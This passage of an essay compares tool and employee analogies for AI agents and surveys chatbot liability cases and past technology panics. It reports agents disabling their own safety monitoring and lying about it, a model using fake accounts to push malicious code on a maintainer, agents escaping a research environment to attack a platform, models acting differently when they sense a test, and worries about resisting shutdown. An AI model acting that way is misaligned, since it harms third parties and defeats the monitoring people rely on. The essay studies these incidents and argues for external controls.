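Both sets of questions are sensible, and an owner who asks only one will miss something. If she sees only a defect, she may wait for an update while the agent still has the card. An owner who sees only disobedience may take the card away but never tell the maker, whose other customers run the same software.

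### "Benign", "dishonest" or "foreseeable"

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring during routine coding work. One of them then falsely told a user that it hadn't done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that the company thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but didn't yet have a "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring.

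Both explanations resemble complaints about a worker who is either too eager or sly. Clearer instructions should help with an overeager agent but would do little about one that avoids monitoring, and nobody could rely on the reports of an agent that does that. The false statement doesn't settle which explanation is right, because an agent that has lost track of its work can also get its report wrong.

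In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reported no real-world harm. In August Anthropic said only that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about evaluating such agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's later *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) was much harsher, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had investigated in the meantime, so it may have changed its description because it had learned more.

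AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. It accepted part of the responsibility, admitting that its "evaluation design choices" had to some degree enabled the behaviour (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says this and several similar incidents involved a failure of supervision, because nobody was monitoring the agents.

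Anthropic trained the model and AISI designed the test, so each accepted a description that reflected badly on its own work, which makes both descriptions more believable. OpenAI's description of its own agents' conduct as "benign" is the milder reading, so it deserves less weight until the company can explain what happened.

Whether "dishonesty" is the right word depends partly on what the model treated as real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. We might excuse an actor who fires a gun on a film set after being told it was empty, but not one who convinced himself of this with bad arguments. The question of what the agent believed arises only for people who see it as more than a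 tool, because tools don't have beliefs.

The testers' instructions to the model matter for the same reason. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. An employee could offer the incorrect instructions as an excuse, while with a tool the mismatch would be a set-up mistake.

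California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a court to judge OpenAI's conduct rather than that of its agents. In July 2026 hundreds of these agents got out of a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, calls the models "complex software" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, reported that Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines". OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

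But the complaint also describes the models in words that suit a person, alleging that they often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to complete their tasks. The claim that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack depends on the company knowing that its agents tended to behave this way. Similarly, an employer who sends out a worker with a known record of theft is more to blame than one who had no warning.

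### Who is responsible when software "decides"

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that describing AI in words meant for people usually favours the company. A law that refers to a decision by AI leaves out the people who chose the training data, objectives and thresholds, and those who decided to act on the output. Responsibility seems less clear when a system is said to have "decided" something than when a company is said to have configured, tested and deployed a model with known limits.

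Brookings therefore wants laws to use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for software, and to keep "decide" for people and institutions. For example, a rule could name the contractor that runs a face-matching algorithm, the developer that trained it and the threshold for a match, instead of stating that AI verifies identity.

The same method improves the account of the flour. "The agent lied about the mill" becomes "The bakery let a company's agent use its card, and the agent placed an order that its instructions excluded and produced a report naming another mill." The longer version adds the bakery and the company but loses a useful warning. We expect that someone who has lied once may lie again, so an owner who reads "lied" has a reason to check the agent's earlier reports.

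Brookings is right that people choose an AI system's objectives and where to use it. But nobody chose the particular steps that the agents took against Hugging Face, so a full list of human decisions would still leave part of the event unexplained. California's complaint offers a way round this, since a company can be responsible for a kind of conduct it should have expected even if it never chose the particular act. (How courts decide who answers for an AI's acts is a matter for the next section.)

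In Hou and colleagues' experiment, describing AI with human-like verbs didn't seem to make readers blame developers less. Brookings' advice therefore matters more for statutes and contracts, where failing to name who has a duty can leave nobody responsible for it.

AI companies often mix the language of products with the language of employees. OpenAI has started to publish reports of unexpected model behaviour under a scheme set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, much as carmakers announce faults. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged "reckless" and deceptive behaviour in its Mythos Preview model, but added that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Pointing to earlier versions is a reasonable way to defend a product but would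 be an odd way to defend an employee.

### Nadella's powerful insiders

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), uses the employee analogy without blaming the agent. He begins by noting that engineers could trace what older software did to a specific piece of code, but they can't trace a model's behaviour to specific training data or settings inside the model. This weakens the tool analogy where it is most useful, because it is hard to repair a defect that nobody can locate.

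Nadella wants companies to treat models as insider risks, the security term for people who already have access to important systems. Any capable insider can do damage without malice, by making a mistake or coming under an attacker's control. Companies have spent decades learning to limit that damage by giving insiders identities, restricting their access and logging what they do. Nadella adds that these controls must sit outside the model, that no model should verify its own work, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

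Neely (2026) illustrates the argument in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* with a bank, which doesn't let a brilliant analyst sign for the treasury account because ability and authority are separate. Similarly, the bakery's payment system could refuse any order to the forbidden mill, whatever the agent tried or reported.

The main advantage of these precautions is that they work even when no one knows why an agent acted as it did. OpenAI doesn't know whether its agents were overeager or evasive, but a monitor that no agent can switch off is a good safeguard in either case.

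The analogy has limits, though. Fear of dismissal or prison restrains human insiders, but there is no reason to assume it restrains a model. All copies of a model also share the same faults, as with chatbot therapists. Nadella recommends using several models for important work and treating each as compromised from the start. These precautions are stricter than those most employers take with their staff.

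Nadella's argument also places responsibility on the organisation that uses the model, regardless of the provider's assurances. This avoids the gap that worries Brookings, but it also serves the interests of Microsoft, which sells both AI models and the security software to contain them. While a bank may be able to contain a model itself, a small business such as a bakery mostly has to rely on the model's maker.

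In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to guide development with a revised version from 2027.

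People don't write codes of conduct for tools such as forklifts. A code of conduct for AI models is useful only if training on it changes what they do, including in situations that its authors didn't foresee. Nadella's controls are supposed to work even if the training doesn't change the models' behavior.

### Predictions that researchers could check

The tool and employee analogies lead us to expect different results in at least three kinds of test.

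| Test | If the agent is like a tool | If the agent is like an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one fault, then look for related ones | Only faults with the same cause disappear | Related faults become rarer too |
| Explain the reason for a rule instead of correcting one breach | The explanation helps no more than the correction | The explanation helps more, especially in new situations |
| Remove the signs that anyone is watching | Conduct stays the same | Conduct may get worse |

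Anthropic already uses explanation to train Claude. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) replaced a list of separate principles with reasons for acting in certain ways.

Researchers could test this with the bakery's rule. Suppose the owner avoids the mill because its flour may contain traces of nuts. Researchers could take three copies of an agent that sometimes breaks the rule, train one on corrected flour orders and another for equally long on the reason for the rule, and leave the third unchanged. Then they would offer each copy a free sample of oats from the same mill, which the rule doesn't mention. If the copy trained on corrected orders stopped ordering the flour but accepted the oats, while the copy trained on the reason refused both, the prediction based on the employee analogy would have been more accurate.

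In replays of the July test, AISI told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, and the model attacked just as often. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. Missing information was therefore not the main problem, which counts against comparing Mythos 5 to a well-meaning employee who needed better instructions. But the results fit both a dishonest employee and a tool whose answers to questions have little connection with its actions. The replays also didn't test explanation in training, because the researchers supplied a fact during the task.

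One of OpenAI's repairs looks more like fixing a defect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared while staff used a model built for long tasks. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. OpenAI also found that models that did better on tests based on real incidents later behaved more safely in use. It would help to know whether this improvement extended to incidents unlike those in the tests, since the two analogies differ on those cases.

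Tests of whether models behave differently when unobserved are becoming harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test were connected to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about whether this made the choices better or worse.

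The same doubt applies to the replays, in which newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The answer matters to the bakery, because it can't rely on a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested to handle an ordinary flour order.

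Even if an agent clearly behaved differently when observed, that wouldn't prove it was sly. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road because people had programmed them to. Training could produce a similar pattern in a model without anyone intending it, so researchers would still need to find out what caused the difference.

### Could the agent be a victim?

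People who compare agents to employees usually give them an employee's duties but not an employee's rights. Nadella's insider has an identity and an activity log, but no working hours and nobody to complain to. That is consistent if the comparison is only about security, but if agents were like people in the ways that matter morally, a company or a customer could also wrong them.

Anthropic has started to act on this possibility. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), it announced a ban in October 2026 on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, and the ban took effect on 12 November. It covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests count for their own sake, but its November report on Mythos 5.2 included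 an assessment of the model's welfare. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thought the assessment contained few surprises.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", as TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026). Suleyman fears that if companies tell models in training that their welfare matters, the models will become very hard to control.

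Either objection could be right without the other. If models feel nothing, a ban on extreme abuse protects nobody, but users lose little by it. The objection about control applies even if models do suffer, because a model that has learned to protect itself may resist being switched off.

The control objection also applies more to training than to the ban. A rule about what customers may type doesn't require Anthropic to teach Claude anything about its own interests, although later models may learn of the rule from news reports in their training data. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to generally put safety first, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight. The company is therefore betting that a model can accept human control even if its makers take its welfare seriously.

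Researchers could test that bet by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that one is also taught that its welfare matters, and comparing how often each accepts shutdown or works around a restriction. The test should include situations that the models don't recognise as tests. If the copy taught that its welfare matters resisted more often, companies would have a good reason to be careful about what they teach models about themselves.

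That experiment wouldn't show whether either copy can suffer, and neither would asking the models, because a company can train a model to claim or deny feelings. Even if the employee analogy correctly predicted how agents behave in every test, it wouldn't show whether they can suffer, since an agent might respond to reasons as a person does without feeling anything.

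## Product, service or speech: analogies in court

A bakery owner can switch between treating an agent as a tool and as an employee, but a judge has less freedom because the claims an injured person can bring depend on the category. Legislators wrote few of the relevant rules with chatbots in mind, so judges compare chatbots with things that earlier courts have classified, as British judges did when they compared lifts and cranes with a bottle of ginger beer.

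The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US injury law, makes analogy part of its definition of a product. A product is tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are "sufficiently analogous" to those of tangible property. An app is not tangible, so a lawyer who wants to call one a product has to argue that it is distributed and used like something that is.

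| If the chatbot is… | What an injured user must show | Things courts have put in this category |
|---|---|---|
| a product | It had a defect that caused the injury, even if the maker was careful | Cars, water heaters, chairs |
| a service | The provider owed the user a duty of care, was careless, and so caused the injury | Facebook, in one California ruling |
| speech | An exception such as defamation or incitement applies; otherwise the First Amendment, which protects free speech, may block the claim | Books, films, video games |

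The first two rows can differ less than they seem to. The product category gives an injured person an additional claim, because they can still accuse the maker of carelessness. For a faulty design, courts often ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative, which is close to asking whether it was careful. McGuireWoods' *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (2026) points out that this test is awkward for software such as social media, where a "safer" design might just be a less effective one. The speech category matters most to defendants because it can end a lawsuit before anyone hears evidence about the harm.

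### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, whose death Senator Padilla cited in arguing for California's toy ban, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. The app offers chatbots called Characters, and Sewell mostly talked to ones that imitated people from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became withdrawn, gave up basketball and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the Characters. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. Sewell's parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with that Character and died by suicide.

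Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The facts above are her allegations. The *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) takes them as true because, at that stage, the judge had to decide only whether they would support a claim if proved.

As their main defence, the company's lawyers likened the case to "earlier dismissed suits about music, movies, television, and video games" (quoted in Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). In such suits, families blamed a song or a game for a suicide or a killing, and judges rejected the claims on free speech grounds. The lawyers also argued that Character.AI was a service, so product liability law did not apply. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, Garcia replied that predictive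 text is not speech, and that the company could have checked ages and filtered obscene material without changing how it offered any speech.

Judge Anne Conway ruled on 21 May 2025. She first decided that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. Her analogy was a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young men who could not buy beer from him. (The seller in that case was in fact a woman, but the reasoning is the same.)

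Conway then asked whether the Characters' output was speech at all. The defendants had compared the Characters to computer-controlled figures in video games and to people on social media, and both media involve protected speech. She did not reject these comparisons but found them incomplete, because she needed to know how Character.AI resembled those media rather than whether it did. The lawyers had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. In Bartha's terms, they had listed shared features without connecting them to the conclusion.

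Conway drew instead on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media moderation. Barrett questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. In the case before her, Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage", which left the company free to try again with better arguments.

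Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. One court had refused to do so when a mother blamed the game *Mortal Kombat* for her son's death. But when a driver allegedly distracted by Lyft's app hit someone, a Florida court treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned its design, not any idea in it. Conway applied the same distinction. Garcia objected to sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, but also to the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the Characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Conway therefore treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

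The claim against Google also survived, on the theory that Google had supplied a component, much as one firm supplies parts for another's car. The negligence claim survived too, because Conway found that Character Technologies had created a foreseeable risk that it could control. Garcia would therefore still have had a case if the court had treated the app only as a service.

In July 2025 the court refused to allow an early appeal, and on 7 January 2026 the parties announced a settlement, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. *The Listener's First Amendment* says Conway treated the app as a product for these claims without holding that it is one. That is a fair reading, since the decision came before either side had presented evidence.

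### Are chatbots like video games, and games like books?

The comparison with games appealed to the defence because the Supreme Court had already protected games as speech by comparing them with older media. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the court struck down California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that games, like books, plays and films, communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. California objected that games are interactive, but Scalia answered that choose-your-own-adventure books had let young readers decide the plot since 1969.

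Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the law was invalid, but thought the majority too quick to assume that playing a violent game is like reading a violent book. The majority had compared games to books on the feature that mattered for free speech, while Alito was considering features that might matter for harm.

The legal scholar Clay Calvert extends Scalia's reasoning to chatbots in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank. He argues that chatbots, too, communicate ideas through characters and dialogue, and that a user who steers the conversation is doing what players and readers already did. Calvert adds that Barrett was writing about platforms selecting and removing other people's posts, whereas a chatbot produces new words. And since Conway had accepted that the case concerned users' right to *receive* speech, it was odd to ask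 whether anyone at the company had made an editorial choice.

These are good objections to Conway's reasoning. The law professor Eric Goldman argues more bluntly in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that stringing words together is what speech means, so the only open question is who is speaking. Jane Bambauer points out in Reason's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* that Conway herself called the chatbot's output expression when she distinguished it from the app.

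The best reply to Calvert is that people write a video game's dialogue and every page of an adventure book, but they don't write generative AI's output in the same way. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, using the same video game comparison. Amodei wrote that a game character says a line because a person programmed it in, and that generative AI "is not like that at all".

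Whether this difference matters depends on why the law protects speech. It matters a great deal that nobody chose the Character's words if the purpose is to protect speakers, but much less if the purpose is to protect listeners, who can learn from a sentence that nobody wrote. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* avoids choosing between these purposes by likening AI to any other tool for expression. That analogy fits someone who uses a chatbot to draft a letter to a newspaper better than it fits Sewell's conversations, because neither he nor the company chose the Character's replies.

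Goldman thinks the output is plainly speech but is uncomfortable celebrating a listener's right to receive it when the listener was allegedly addicted to it and used it to harm himself.

Classifying the output as speech would not end every lawsuit. When ChatGPT falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as an embezzler, a Georgia judge applied ordinary defamation law, as if a publisher had printed the story. OpenAI won in May 2025, partly because Walters could not show that the company was at fault. But parents like Garcia are not suing for defamation, and Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects free-speech protection to defeat most claims like theirs unless they meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

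### The airline that blamed its chatbot

A company can also try to escape liability by treating its chatbot as a separate party. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. Another page of the website contradicted this, and the airline refused to give Moffatt the reduction.

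In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It compared the chatbot to an ordinary web page and held that the airline was responsible for both. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages.

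The employee analogy would have led to the same result, because employers are usually liable for what their staff tell customers. Only a comparison with an independent person could have helped the airline, and the airline had nothing to support that comparison. The decision does not bind other courts, but later defendants have had little reason to repeat the argument.

Neil Richards and William Smart had warned against this kind of comparison a decade earlier, in *How Should the Law Think About Robots?* They use the term "android fallacy" for the assumption that the law should treat a machine as a person because it looks or acts like one. They want lawmakers to look at what a robot can do and at the people who build and use it.

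A court can refuse to treat a companion chatbot as a person and still consider what happens to users who do. Garcia alleged that the Characters said "Uhm", appeared to be typing and often insisted that they were real people, and that Sewell was not mature enough to understand that they weren't. She alleged that this resemblance to a person was one of the product's defects.

In *Robots as Legal Metaphors* (2016), Ryan Calo studied the reverse comparison, in which judges describe people as robots. He found that judges tend to use the word for someone who carries out another's will without using their own judgment, a picture he thought was becoming outdated. A judge who applied it to a language model would assume that someone had told the model to write each sentence, and Amodei's remark suggests that this assumption would be wrong.

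### Social media companies and OpenAI

Conway borrowed her method from lawsuits over social media. In 2023 a federal court in California examined each feature the plaintiffs had challenged instead of deciding whether whole platforms were products. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) lists endless scrolling, push notifications and missing parental controls among those features. A California state court had earlier called Facebook "more akin to a service than a product", though it did not consider the recommendation algorithm separately.

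By February 2026 more than 2,200 cases were active in the federal proceedings. In the parallel state proceedings, Judge Carolyn Kuhl sent claims to a jury, with the first trial due to begin on 27 January 2026, according to *Judge Rules Social Media Giants Must Face a Jury* (2025), an announcement by Panish Shea Ravipudi, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. Such trials test whether a design hurt a particular young person. They are less useful for settling whether something is a product, because a judge normally decides that question.

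Meta reached a settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026. Two months later, eight states sued OpenAI, and many of their claims echoed those against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The social media analogy has therefore given prosecutors ready-made arguments as well as a way of thinking about chatbots.

Private plaintiffs are taking the same approach. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes eight of them, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The cases are officially titled "product liability cases", while OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings. The order grouping the cases does not decide who is right.

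The parents of Adam Raine, after whom California named its 2026 chatbot law, argue in their suit that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. Analogies matter under this test because they shape what customers expect. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a search engine may expect it to return whatever they ask for, while someone who thinks of it as a counsellor will expect it to notice a crisis. A jury would have to decide which expectation is ordinary, and the company's advertising would be good evidence.

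OpenAI disputes the cause of Adam's death. It told the court that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Classifying ChatGPT as a product, a service or speech will not settle what caused his death. Even under product liability, where carelessness is irrelevant, his parents must show that a defect contributed to it.

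Plaintiffs switch analogies too. Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in May 2026 over a shooting at Florida State University. As Rinkerman describes the complaint, it treats ChatGPT as both a defective product and a dangerous object that OpenAI carelessly entrusted to the gunman, as someone might lend a car to a child. It also describes some of the conversations as "co-conspiring", which only a person can do. In another suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy treat ChatGPT as the provider of a professional service. They allege that it in effect practised medicine without a licence when it planned how she should reduce her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

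OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, it argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT cannot be a product. The first argument makes ChatGPT sound like a reference book. In Joshi's account, ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions, which makes it sound like an accomplice. The conversations should show which comparison is closer, and a judge could read them without first choosing an analogy.

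Congress could decide by statute whether AI systems count as products. The AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product liability law to them, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Courts would still have to decide whether the First Amendment protects AI output, since a statute cannot remove that protection.

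### Can a judge divide an app into parts?

Conway's method is attractive because it makes a separate comparison for each complaint, so, as with Adam's Law, nobody has to decide what a chatbot most resembles.

Goldman thinks the method is "completely nonsensical". He argues that design is part of a developer's expression, that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring age checks online. The second argument is stronger for some features than for others. The third has weakened since June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages, though that ruling concerned sexual material and not chatbots generally.

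| Garcia's complaint | Can a judge assess it without judging what a Character said? | A familiar counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| No age check | Yes | Tablets without a child-resistant cap |
| No way to report a problem | Yes | A lift without an alarm button |
| No way to exclude indecent content | Partly, since someone must define "indecent" | A television without a parental lock |
| Human mannerisms, such as "Uhm" | Hardly, since many of them are words | An actor's performance |
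| Remarks about suicide | No | A song or a novel |

The distinction therefore holds at the top of the table but is very hard to draw by the fourth row. Goldman is right that it cannot sort every complaint, but it can still be useful.

Conway's reason for treating Sewell's death as a product case is less convincing. She wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Much the same is true of media that courts have protected. A child can play a violent game only because nobody checked his age, so a lawyer could turn almost any complaint about a game's content into a complaint about its missing age check.

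A stricter test would ask whether fixing the feature would have prevented the harm even if the Characters had kept saying the same things to everyone else. Garcia might have had trouble meeting it. The app was rated 12 and over until August 2024, and Sewell was 14, so an age check that enforced the rating would have let him in. Garcia would have had to show that a careful company would have set a higher limit or given teenagers a different version. She might have succeeded, but the case settled, so no jury heard the argument.

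Examining features one at a time can also hide a danger that comes from combining them. Robin's memory and a Monday afternoon reminder are harmless in a planner, and a friendly tone is harmless in a museum guide. But a lonely teenager may find it hard to stop using an app that has all three, even though a judge who examined each feature separately would find nothing wrong.

Labels for features also cause problems. Goldman thinks Conway should have considered *Angelilli v. Activision*, a case about the gaming platform Roblox in which an Illinois court saw "addictive" as another way of saying that interactive features were engaging. A plaintiff may call a notification addictive when the defendant calls it engaging, and only evidence about its effects on users can show which word is accurate.

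The method is weakest on the complaint at the centre of the ChatGPT cases, which is that OpenAI gave the chatbot a "sycophantic design". Training a model to agree with users is clearly a design choice, since engineers make it before any conversation begins, but it affects only what the chatbot says. Instead of relying on a single sentence, lawyers could run two versions of the model through thousands of the same conversations and count how often each supported a plan for self-harm. That would be good evidence of a defect and of a safer alternative. But someone would still have to decide which replies counted as support, and a judge who did so would be assessing what the chatbot said.

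## How well analogies predicted harm in earlier technology disputes

Courts have to decide what a chatbot resembles before anyone knows how much harm chatbots do. Researchers have had more time to study the technologies in older disputes, so we can compare their findings with what some well-known analogies predicted.

### Comic books as a blight

In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) quotes an analogy from the book about a good gardener who, when a pest attacks one plant, sprays the whole field instead of looking for a fault in that plant. If comics are the pest, reading them should make children delinquent, and removing them should reduce delinquency.

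Wertham's evidence was case studies of troubled children. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*, market surveys at the time found that more than 90% of American children and more than 80% of teenagers read comics. Most delinquents would therefore have been comic readers even if comics had no effect. Wertham needed to compare children who read many comics with similar children who read few, which is not possible with case studies alone.

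The case studies were also unreliable. Researchers gained wide access to Wertham's papers in 2010, and Carol Tilley, who teaches librarianship at Illinois, compared his notes with the book. One 15-year-old, Carlisle, appears in the book as if he were five different boys. Wertham left out Carlisle's remark that he had learned about robbery from films. He also blamed comics for the truancy of a 13-year-old called Dorothy without mentioning that she had a reading disability, belonged to a gang and had run away from home. Wertham had never met Dorothy, who was a colleague's patient.

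SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric* quotes Tilley's 2012 conclusion that Wertham "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence". Tilley added on Boing Boing in 2013 that some of his evidence was unaltered, and bad evidence for a claim doesn't make the claim false. But publishers began censoring their comics in 1954, and Orben points out that adolescent aggression remained a major problem. Delinquency might have been worse without the censorship, but nobody has good evidence that it would have been.

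Wertham's gardening analogy failed because he assumed the harm he had to prove. Gardeners know that blight kills plants. Comics were widespread, like blight, but that was no reason to expect them to do damage.

Some of the roughly 200 children who wrote to the Senate subcommittee investigating comics offered a better analogy. They pointed out that fairy tales, Poe and Shakespeare also contain murder and sex. If the analogy held, comics would do about as much harm as the books in a school library.

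### Video games as combat training

Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer, compared violent video games to flight simulators, which can teach people to fly without touching an aircraft. He called the games "murder simulators" and noted that the US Marine Corps had licensed the shooting game *Doom* for training. Both of the students who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in April 1999 had played *Doom*, and journalists and politicians were blaming the game within days, according to Third Bit's *Moral Panics and the Video Game Debate* (2026).

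*Why are kids shooting their classmates?*, published in Christianity Today in 1998, argues that people have a built-in aversion to killing, so killers need training, and that children now get some of that training from violent entertainment. This argument is better than Wertham's because it explains how the harm would happen. The army trained soldiers through repetition and desensitisation, and UnHerd reports that this had more than doubled the share who fired their weapons by the Korean War. However, historians have questioned the original figures on how few soldiers fired, so the link between training and firing was uncertain even in the army.

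The best-known estimate of the games' effect comes from *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018), which combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people for between three months and four years. Those who played more violent games were later more physically aggressive, even after the researchers adjusted for how aggressive they had been at the start. The standardised effect was 0.113, and it fell to about 0.08 when the researchers included all the other factors they had data on.

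An effect of 0.08 means that someone one standard deviation above average in violent play would be expected to score 0.08 standard deviations above average in later aggression. This would move a typical player from the 50th percentile of aggression to about the 53rd.

Researchers disagree about whether this effect matters. In Scientific American, Jay Hull, who co-wrote the study, calls media violence one of several risk factors and says it deserves some attention. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson replies that the effect is so small that it is essentially meaningless. Other critics suspect that an effect of this size could come from the measurement methods, such as asking players to rate how violent their own games are.

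The dispute was still going on in June 2026, when *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* answered a critical reanalysis of a 2024 study. One disagreement was over how to score a teenager who plays several games. The original researchers had used the most violent of up to three games, partly because they didn't know how long each teenager had spent on each one.

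Both sides are arguing about something much milder than what Grossman predicted. Aggression in these studies includes acts such as hitting someone, whereas calling games murder simulators implies that they produce murderers. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* (2025) reports that an American Psychological Association task force linked violent games to aggression but found too little evidence to connect them with crime. Youth violence in the United States also fell steeply from the mid-1990s, while gaming spread. Games could still have had a small effect that other changes outweighed, but they clearly didn't turn large numbers of young people into killers.

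So the analogy may have been right about the direction of the effect but badly wrong about its size. One likely reason is that pilots and marines train for a job they intend to do, with instructors and realistic equipment. A teenager playing *Doom* on a keyboard usually has no such intention and learns little about handling a gun.

### Carbon nanotubes as a new asbestos

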